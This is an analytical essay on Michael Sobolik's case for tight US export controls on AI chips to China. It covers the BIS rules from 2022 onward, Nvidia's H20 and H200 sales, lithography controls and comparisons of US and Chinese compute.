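# Michael Sobolik's case for tight US export controls on AI chips to China

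## Who Sobolik is and the chip rules he is judging

Michael Sobolik is an American analyst of US–China relations who wants the United States to keep its best AI chips out of China. The country has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, first under President Biden and then, with reversals, under President Trump. Sobolik thinks the restrictions have worked, though poor enforcement has weakened them, and that the second Trump administration gave away an advantage by loosening them. The most prominent critic of the controls is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, who has told Trump that they failed.

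Sobolik was a legislative assistant in the Senate from 2014 to 2019 and drafted bills on subjects including China, Russia, Taiwan and North Korea, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's profile, *Michael Sobolik*. He worked for Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. He then spent several years at the Council, a Washington think tank, where he ran the Indo-Pacific programme, before moving to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Hudson's own page, *Michael Sobolik*, listed him as a nonresident senior fellow by November 2026. His 2024 book, *Countering China's Great Game*, argues that the United States is losing a new cold war with the Chinese Communist Party because it only reacts to Beijing's moves. It focuses on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and loans abroad. Sobolik considers the initiative a geopolitical scheme and argues that Washington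 should exploit its weakness, imperial overstretch. A review for the Council on Foreign Relations said this approach would leave no room for cooperation between the two countries.

That book is about infrastructure, but its reasoning also applies to chips. In 2025, Sobolik's *Thinking Too Small* called for "a protracted cold war to leverage our advantages and exploit CCP weaknesses". In it, he complained that Trump sees relations with Beijing as a trade negotiation in which any policy can become a bargaining chip. Someone who thinks this way will judge an export rule mainly by whether it keeps China behind, and much less by what it costs American firms. In *Bankrolling Our Own Downfall*, published in early 2026, Sobolik acknowledged that a ban on advanced AI chips cuts US companies' revenue, but wrote that hobbling the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is worth the loss.

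### What the rules control

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do the enormous number of simple multiplications and additions that AI models need, many of them at once. Compute is the amount of computing power that a company or country can use.

AI developers use compute for training and inference. During training, chips process large amounts of text or images and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it a question. Training a large model can take thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, even fast chips sit idle. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which is called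 its interconnect bandwidth.

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules on which products need a licence, decides on applications and enforces the rules and its decisions. A licence requirement works as a ban for as long as BIS intends to refuse applications, but BIS can allow sales again by approving them, without removing any chips from the controlled list. Much of the later dispute over sales to China is about this discretion.

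### October 2022: a limit with two parts

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that the controls stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The government argued that advanced chips speed up the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear ones, and help states track and monitor their citizens. The rule also restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and required Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or produce certain chips in China.

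Under BIS's chip limit, a processor needed a licence only if it both calculated above a certain speed and exchanged data with other chips above a certain rate.

BIS measures the speed by what it now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to write each number. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work to process. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,600, and so does a chip that performs 200 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful just because it handles numbers half as long.

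Nvidia responded within weeks. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Fortune* that in November 2022 Huang altered the company's two flagship AI processors, the A100 and the newer H100, and renamed them the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded both the speed and interconnect limits, so the company could not ship it to China without a licence. The A800 calculated just as fast and therefore had the same TPP, but Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips until they fell under the interconnect threshold. Because the A800 exceeded only one of the two limits, it needed no licence.

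| Chip | Speed (TPP) over the limit? | Interconnect over the limit? | Under the October 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes | Yes | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | Yes | No | Free to ship | Licence needed |

A two-part limit makes some sense if the worry is a supercomputer, where thousands of chips must work as one. But engineers can work around a slow link by dividing a training job so that less data has to cross between chips, or by buying more chips and accepting some waiting. Slower calculation is much harder to make up for, and the A800's calculating speed had not been reduced.

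### October 2023: the gap closes

BIS came to largely the same view. When it rewrote the controls on October 17, 2023, it said the original ones had left China able to buy chips that could train AI models at very nearly the cutting-edge level, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* noted, so speed alone could now bring a chip under control. The A800 had slower links than the A100 but the same TPP, so both chips now needed a licence. BIS also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, which made it harder to stay under the speed limit by using small but very dense processors.

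A senior official named the A800 and H800 as the targets, The Columbian reported, and Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 7.8% that day. Nvidia replied, correctly, that it complied with all applicable regulations; the government was tightening the rules because they had allowed these chips. The same package tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, and BIS added 13 Chinese entities to its blacklist, by the count of the law firm Baker McKenzie. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read the update as an attempt both to close gaps exposed over the previous year and to keep pace with the technology, a task that has no end. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits, and the fight over that chip in 2025 drew Sobolik into the subject in earnest.

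There is no known comment by Sobolik on the October 2022 rule or its 2023 successor, though he was interested in the wider field. In June 2021 he told the *Washington Free Beacon*, in remarks reproduced by the American Foreign Policy Council, that it was "strange" that a Biden sanctions order left out Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers. His concern then was repression, as he said Sugon's machines had supported predictive policing in Xinjiang. In August 2023 he hosted a podcast episode on export controls and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, but the views in it are those of his guest, the former Commerce official Nazak Nikakhtar. The Council's list of his testimony to Congress between 2021 and 2024 covers Southeast Asia, the budget for US island territories and China's overseas development projects. Chips seem to have become a main subject for him only in 2025.

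### The AI diffusion rule

Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, chips barred from export to China could still reach it through third countries, and no change to the definition of a controlled chip could solve this. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule meant to address the problem by controlling AI chips worldwide. Its official name was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, but most people call it the AI diffusion rule.

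The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, with the strictness depending on the destination. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, faced almost no restriction. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get no advanced chips. Nearly all other countries fell into a middle group with a cap on the number of chips. A provider could raise its cap by meeting strict security standards and reporting rules, and a country could raise its cap by reaching an understanding with the US government.

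The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. The reasoning is that anyone who holds the weights, which training produces, can run the model without having paid for the compute used to train it. A country that restricts only chip exports therefore still lets others obtain the models it trains on those chips.

Supporters saw the AI diffusion rule as a way to cut off smuggling at the source. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* paired it with a second rule that made chip factories scrutinize their customers more closely, after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced chips that ended up with Huawei. Together the two rules were meant to shut "every off-ramp China could take". *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, called the diffusion rule essential to winning the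 competition with China and asked the new administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so the position it argued for also served its commercial interest.

Critics thought the rule would help China. Brookings, another Washington think tank, published a prediction that the rule would lower world demand for American-designed chips and push other countries to build computing systems without them. Matt Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute complained in The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race* that the US agencies lacked the resources to run such a scheme, and that China would have "a much freer hand to compete globally" while American firms waited for their paperwork.

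Which side was right depends largely on whether countries in the middle group could get chips elsewhere if they ran short of American ones. If Huawei could supply them, the caps would give it a market; otherwise, the caps would mostly slow down data centres that might have leaked chips to China. Mittelsteadt's objection holds either way, because an understaffed licensing office delays honest buyers. But BIS abandoned the rule before enforcing it, so there is no evidence from practice to settle any of this.

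That happened in May 2025, just before Trump visited the Gulf states. According to a legal note on Mondaq, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and said it would publish a notice to formalise the rescission and later issue a replacement. An agency can stop enforcing a regulation by announcement, but it has to publish the notice to repeal it, so the May announcement left the rule unenforced but not yet formally repealed.

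Exporters went back to the earlier rules, which another legal note on Mondaq said the change had not affected. Just Security reported that sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed approval under the older Biden-era controls. The Commerce Department did not clear 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, its newest generation, for the Emirati company G42 until November 2025. Burnham (2025), writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, wanted a successor that would screen foreign investment, align other countries' export controls and make sure that customers shared American foreign-policy interests. Narrower steps have followed, including a June 2026 decision to block sales to Chinese companies located outside mainland China. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed that decision.

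No comment by Sobolik on the diffusion rule has come to light either. *The Cost of American Prosperity*, which he published on June 2, 2025, weeks after BIS dropped the rule, listed the trade and technology measures for which Trump deserved credit. They included the ban on Nvidia's modified chips for China and the "sweeping export controls on Huawei-produced chips". The second item is almost certainly the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips that BIS issued together with the rescission, but Sobolik did not mention the rescission itself. In July he warned that the American AI partnership with Abu Dhabi could give China access to high-end chips, which is the danger the middle group's caps were meant to address. That warning is not enough to infer that he wanted the caps.

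### His verdict on the controls as a whole

Sobolik judges the controls as a whole. In July 2025, in Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI*, a policy memo mostly about robots, he wrote that they had been "largely successful". His evidence was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operated 87 AI data centres as of June 2025, against 39 for Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei. This is weak evidence, because a count of data centres doesn't show how many chips are inside or how good they are. The memo also gives no figure from before October 2022, so there is no way to separate the effect of the controls from the head start that American cloud companies already had. Sobolik then makes a weaker claim that is much easier to defend, that US chipmakers have kept the upper hand "in part due to" the controls.

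The memo also criticizes several administrations for failing to enforce the controls, and says China has smuggled in advanced chips through front companies. Both judgments can be true, because poorly enforced controls can still slow China down. Sobolik has continued to hold both. When Huang argued that the controls had failed, Sobolik replied in August 2025, in The Dispatch's *America Hands China an AI Advantage*, that the story was "divorced from reality". FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders with Sobolik as first signatory, credits the first Trump administration with denying China the tools to make leading-edge chips and the Biden administration with extending the controls to the chips. Two months later, in *America's NIMBY Problem with China* (2026), Sobolik wrote that successive administrations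 had enforced the measures against Huawei "imperfectly, at times haphazardly", but that the measures had still given the United States an edge at the frontier of AI.

Nvidia could sell the A800 to China, however, because BIS had set the limits in its October 2022 controls in the wrong place, not because it enforced them poorly. The sales were legal, so more inspectors would not have stopped them. For about a year, Chinese companies could buy processors that calculated as fast as the ones Washington had meant to deny them.

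## Why he thinks computing power decides the AI race

China's purchases of the A800 did harm only if chips matter as much as Sobolik thinks. In the robotics memo he wrote for the Hudson Institute in July 2025, he argued that progress in AI depends on high-end chips for compute, power generation to run the data centres, and skilled people to build and train the models. Better chips do more calculations in less time and with less energy, so the country with more of them has a better chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can apply what it has learned to new tasks in new settings. Sobolik also expects the winner of the AI race to dominate every downstream industry, including robotics. He called superior computing power America's "greatest advantage over China in the AI race".

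The argument also assumes that China has enough electricity and engineers. If it were short of either, that shortage would hold it back whatever chips it had, and chip controls would add little. Sobolik does not compare the two countries on power or talent in the memo, but his Hudson colleague David Feith (2026) later did. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith told a Senate committee that China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources, and that compute is likely to be the decisive factor. On this view, compute is a bottleneck, so denying China chips hurts it more than denying it anything else would.

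In a June 2026 letter published by FDD Action, Sobolik and his co-signatories put the point more strongly. They list five factors, adding data and diffusion (the spread of AI through an economy) to the original three. They call compute "foundational" and say that nobody can build or run frontier AI systems without the most advanced chips. A single frontier model trained on second-rate chips would disprove this, but not the 2025 memo's weaker claim that more chips give a country better odds.

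### How large the American lead is

Sobolik measured the US lead by comparing 87 American data centres with 39 Chinese ones. The figures match a survey by three Oxford researchers, summarized in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The researchers used the customer websites of nine cloud providers to map AI computing hubs worldwide, so data centres that companies build only for themselves would probably not appear. Data centres also differ enormously in size. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

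Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has better measures. One uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI compute has ended up since 2022. Another, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimates who owns it. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what China can use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts individual AI processors without adjusting for the greater power of the American ones.

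Epoch AI compares new production by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's. It measures output in "H100-equivalents", which it calculates by dividing each chip's total processing performance by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips made.

| Measure | United States | China | Rough ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, mid-2025 | 87 (three companies) | 39 (three companies) | 2 to 1 | Hudson Institute |
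| AI processors, end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 | CSIS |
| Location of AI compute since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Chip output in 2026, H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 | Epoch AI |

Sobolik's measure made the American lead look much smaller than it is. The last row overstates the lead a little, because Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end processors in 2026 and that Huawei will take more than half of the domestic market. But even twice Huawei's output would be under 8% of Nvidia's, and Nvidia is not America's only chip designer. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors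 and China's AI Military Ambitions*, estimates Huawei's position as lower still, with its newest chips at less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Sobolik also relies on complaints from China. He quotes Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Sobolik dates the remark to 2024 in the memo and to 2023 in another text. The memo's date is correct, since the remark comes from a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The same interviewers had spoken to Liang a year earlier, which may explain the error. The year matters because Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 to China for most of 2023.

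Two years later Liang seemed to go further. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reported on minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting at which Liang attributed every American advantage in talent, models and applications to computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. But Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek then suspended its fundraising, which suggests that the minutes were at least partly genuine. Even so, Liang was asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to blame a shortage that money could relieve.

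Money had also become a problem. DeepSeek had raised more than $7 billion in May, but according to the minutes, Liang said spending all of it on compute would not pay for a model as large as the biggest existing ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs lack both chips and capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American companies would still outspend their Chinese rivals if Washington dropped every control, so Sobolik can't attribute the whole compute gap to export policy.

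Sobolik also cites Tencent vice president Wang Qi, who said in 2025 that the "most severe problem" was a shortage of graphics cards and computing resources. Tencent's president was less worried that November, telling analysts that the company had enough chips for its own use but that the shortage was holding back its cloud business, which rents computing to others, as Sun reported for TMTPost. By 2026, Tencent expected Chinese chipmakers to deliver more each month, according to The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending*.

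Comments in January 2026 by Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, support Sobolik's case better. Lin said his team was "stretched thin" because serving customers used most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on its next models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's $1 billion AI IPO week highlights the limits of capital*. A compute shortage today can therefore lead to a worse model next year. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported.

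### The machines that make the chips

A lead in chips lasts only while China can't make equivalent ones, and that depends largely on lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits, which pack more computing into the same area. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, at $150–400 million each. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and the best of them sharpen the image by passing the light through a layer of water.

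At a June 2026 event, recorded in Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026), Sobolik called the first Trump administration's controls on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines one of the most important government decisions of the past seven or eight years. He said they had cut off Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. This account combines two separate measures. The Dutch government, at Washington's urging, has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, which limits what SMIC can make. An American rule from 2020 stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's factories use American technology.

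The EUV ban has held, but Huawei got around the TSMC rule by ordering potentially millions of advanced chips through a shell company, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. It drew on that stock for most of the AI chips it shipped in 2025. So the machine controls deserve more of the credit than the TSMC rule, which supports Sobolik's case for tightening them.

China can still make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the most critical layers two, three or four times. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way by 2022 and is now developing a 5-nanometre process. The numbers are labels for generations of manufacturing, and smaller is newer. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that the 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips may work. It still expects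 China's several hundred DUV immersion machines to print the 1.6 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) that Huawei wants in 2026.

To turn those dies into AI chips, Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's output. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its compute output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. More memory would help, but Huawei would still be limited by its processors, which Epoch expects to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

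To close the DUV gap, Sobolik backs the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170 in the House, S. 4281 in the Senate). The bill would ban the sale and servicing of key chipmaking tools bound for China, including DUV immersion machines. If the United States could not persuade allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls by a set deadline, it would have to tighten its own alone. If necessary, it could use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology.

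A sales ban would come late, because China already owns so many machines. The servicing ban could work faster, since the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it. It could also slow the production of memory, which Chinese companies make with DUV tools. These measures would cause a serious quarrel with the Dutch and probably provoke Chinese retaliation, as the American Enterprise Institute concedes while arguing for similar ones.

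In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export-control bills despite industry concern about new limits on chipmaking tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Sobolik's June letter asked congressional leaders to include the MATCH Act in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* later cited reports that a package of amendments to the Senate's NDAA included the export-control bills the paper supported. The House and Senate would still have to agree on a final text.

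### Better algorithms and Chinese chips

Critics reply that chips matter less than Sobolik thinks because developers can do more with fewer of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it "outdated" to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) lists better software and algorithms among the ways round the controls. DeepSeek, for example, believes it has matched leading American companies' results with about a twentieth of their computing power, according to the leaked minutes.

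According to the same minutes, however, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind those companies. Efficient methods let a lab follow the leaders with much less compute, which limits what chip controls can achieve. They don't show that a lab can lead with little compute, because a lab with more chips can use the same methods, and DeepSeek publishes many of its own. In 2024 Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result.

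The quality of Chinese models is harder for Sobolik to explain. A news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cited an Epoch estimate that DeepSeek and Alibaba had cut the gap with the top American models to four months, from an average of seven. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap is much longer, and Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu warned in January 2026 that it might be widening. But by any of these estimates, an American compute advantage of at least seven to one has produced a lead of between a few months and a year and a half. Compute seems to help a great deal, but less than proportionally. Chinese labs also relied on American technology. Most trained on Nvidia chips, some of which were smuggled, and some labs learned from the outputs of American models.

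CSIS suggests that national totals may also mislead because what matters is whether China can gather enough compute in one leading lab. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures. DeepSeek had about 20,000 comparable chips in July 2026, if the minutes are accurate. Beijing could therefore give one lab many times more compute without importing any chips, though other Chinese companies would have to give it up.

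Models trained on Chinese chips challenge the letter's claim more directly. Bresnick notes that Zhipu has released one, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. If it is true, a developer can train a very large model without the most advanced chips, although a large model is not necessarily a frontier one. The example would show that China can supply some of its own compute, but it wouldn't show that compute is unimportant, because Meituan would still have needed 50,000 processors.

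DeepSeek tried Huawei and other Chinese chips for a major model, was disappointed, and moved some of the work to Nvidia chips, according to the report reposted by MEXC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also blames Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's training. By July 2026 Liang was apparently more positive. According to the minutes, he considered Huawei's newest large system comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell systems in performance and price, and saw production capacity as the main constraint. If he is right, Sobolik's case depends increasingly on how many chips China can make, and the controls on chipmaking machines matter more than the ban on selling finished chips.

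### Rare earths and cheap robots

Sobolik names two Chinese strengths that a lead in compute does not offset, one of which is rare earths. Nvidia's chips use dysprosium in their capacitors, and China refines 99.9% of the world's supply, mostly at one plant in Wuxi. In the memo he warned that Beijing could use this to severely restrict American chip production. He thought it could not yet do so without badly hurting itself, because Chinese developers relied on smuggled Nvidia chips.

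Sobolik underestimated how soon China's wider rare-earth monopoly would affect chip policy. China cut off shipments of rare earths and magnets in 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restart them, according to SemiAnalysis. Beijing could therefore weaken the controls without stopping American chip production. Sobolik proposes building a rare-earth supply chain outside China, with long-term government contracts for producers such as MP Materials, which runs a mine in California. He admits that Washington will struggle to carry out several of his other proposals until that supply chain exists.

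China's other strength is adoption. Sobolik thinks Beijing plans to win by spreading cheap, adequate AI through the economy faster than the Americans can. China passed the United States in factory robots per worker in 2021 and Germany in 2023, and in mid-2025 it was on course to build more than half of that year's humanoid robots. He compares this with telecoms, where Huawei used state subsidies to undercut Western suppliers and dominated the market before Washington reacted. At the June 2026 event he said the robot maker Unitree appeared to be ahead "by many metrics" and worried about a "5G Huawei redux".

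Some critics think only adoption matters. The Internet Governance Project, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that national power comes from using a technology across the economy and that the AI race has no end point. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the value of strict chip controls depends on how soon AI far beyond human ability arrives. A lead of a few months could be worth almost any lost sales if such AI is near, but if it is decades away, China has time to catch up in chips and win markets in the meantime.

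Adoption also needs compute, because every use of a model requires inference. Tencent's chip shortage slowed its business of renting AI computing to other companies, which is a form of adoption. But robotics is a problem for Sobolik's theory. He wrote that the winner of the AI race would dominate all downstream industries, yet he sees China ahead in robotics, one of the most important of them, while it is far behind in compute. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's strength to a protected home market and vast production capacity, neither of which chip controls affect, and argues that the West can match them only by pooling allied demand and production.

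Sobolik seems to recognize this, since most of the memo's proposals are not about chips. He wants to ban Chinese robots from the United States, drop tariffs on robot parts from allies and lend more to American manufacturers. He would also restrict exports of ball screws, which turn rotation into straight-line movement, and of the sensors humanoid robots use. European, Japanese and American companies lead in making these parts, but he warned that Chinese manufacturers were already working to replace them.

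## Whether the United States should sell AI chips to China

Sobolik argues that selling AI chips to China gives away part of the American lead. He began making that argument in July 2025, over the H20, Nvidia's cut-down chip for China. The Trump administration had blocked sales of the chip in April, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy. In July the administration promised to license the sales, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take a 15% cut of them.

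In his essay for The Dispatch that month, Sobolik called this 15% of "the profits", but it was 15% of revenue, which is 30% of the profit on a chip that sells for twice what it costs to make. The error doesn't hurt his argument, because he objected that Washington now had a stake in selling "critical defense technology" to its main adversary, and the stake was larger than he said.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

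### The January 2026 rule and what China bought

BIS turned that decision into a regulation in January 2026. It now reviews applications to sell such chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read data from its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains.

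The rule also caps a company's shipments of each product to China at half of what it ships to customers in the United States. CNAS (2026), a defence policy think tank, calculated that China could get almost 900,000 H200-equivalents under this cap, over twice what its own factories were expected to make that year. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, put the cap at about a million H200s, enough to raise the compute China installed in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

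Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay any American order, that the chips won't be used for military or intelligence purposes, and that Chinese customers will screen their own users. McGuire called the policy incoherent because BIS would have to block nearly all sales if it took the certifications seriously. If it didn't, the certifications would offer no protection, since the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a certification is false.

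China then bought far less than the cap allowed. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, although more buyers had licences. Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received the first H200s in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its American licence, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

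In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had then stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $30,000, those sales would equal about 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the number CNAS had feared.

### Whether the H20 was obsolete

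Huang had told Trump that the H20 was obsolete. Sobolik replied that it was Nvidia's "most powerful semiconductor when it comes to inference" and that it "outclasses" the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Nvidia's specifications show that neither claim was entirely accurate.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
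| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |

These are all "dense" speeds. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because the chip skips some of the numbers that developers have set to zero. Measured the same way, the H100 and H200 calculate 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Dividing the H200's sparse speed by the H20's dense speed gives 13.4, which is meaningless because it mixes the two measures. McGuire wrote that the January rule allowed chips "13 times more powerful" than before. McGuire's figure may come from mixing the measures this way, or from comparing the old legal threshold with the new one.

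The H20's strength is its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. With one user, the H20 therefore generates text about a fifth faster, and most of the H100's extra calculating power goes unused.

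The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once. The chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each user, so calculation becomes the limit. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, which caps the H20 at about 2,100 tokens a second and the H100 at about 14,000. By this simple arithmetic, the H100 becomes faster once it serves more than about 44 users. In practice, that number depends on how people use the model. Long conversations favour the H20 because they add to the data the chip must read for each user. Long prompts need a lot of calculation before the model writes anything, which favours the H100.

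Training resembles the second case because the chip processes huge batches of text together and calculation speed is usually the bottleneck. A developer would need six or seven H20s to replace one H100, plus the electricity and networking to run them.

So the H20 was far from obsolete in 2025, especially as inference was taking up a growing share of AI computing. But it was not Nvidia's best inference chip. The H200 outperforms it on every measure in the table, and Nvidia was already selling its newer Blackwell chips. Sobolik's description is accurate only in the narrower sense that the H20 was better than the banned H100 at some kinds of inference. This dispute mattered less after the H200 decision, because the H200 matches the H100 in computing speed and has much faster memory.

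### Would sales keep China dependent?

The most ambitious argument for selling, made by Huang, the Trump AI adviser David Sacks and the technology executive Aaron Ginn, is that it serves American security. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Each sale also deprives Huawei of a customer, and of revenue and practical experience that would help it improve. Huang said in April 2026 that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee in December that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

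Sobolik answered Ginn in a July 2025 letter in The Wall Street Journal, *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*. He wrote that US companies had accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology in telecoms, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors. Those firms then sold it abroad below market price, he wrote, and the United States came to depend on them.

This history doesn't fit AI chips very well. A company that buys an H200 gets a finished product, without the designs or the machines needed to make another. Smuggled chips already give Chinese engineers something to take apart, so a ban on sales wouldn't prevent copying. But the history does support the suspicion that China buys foreign technology only until it can replace it.

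Beijing's conduct is better evidence. Earlier in 2026, before any H200s had arrived, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the chips should not enter the country. According to AI Directory, citing the *New York Times*, officials told technology companies to avoid the chips except in narrow cases, partly so that they would not depend on a supply Washington could cut off. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry.

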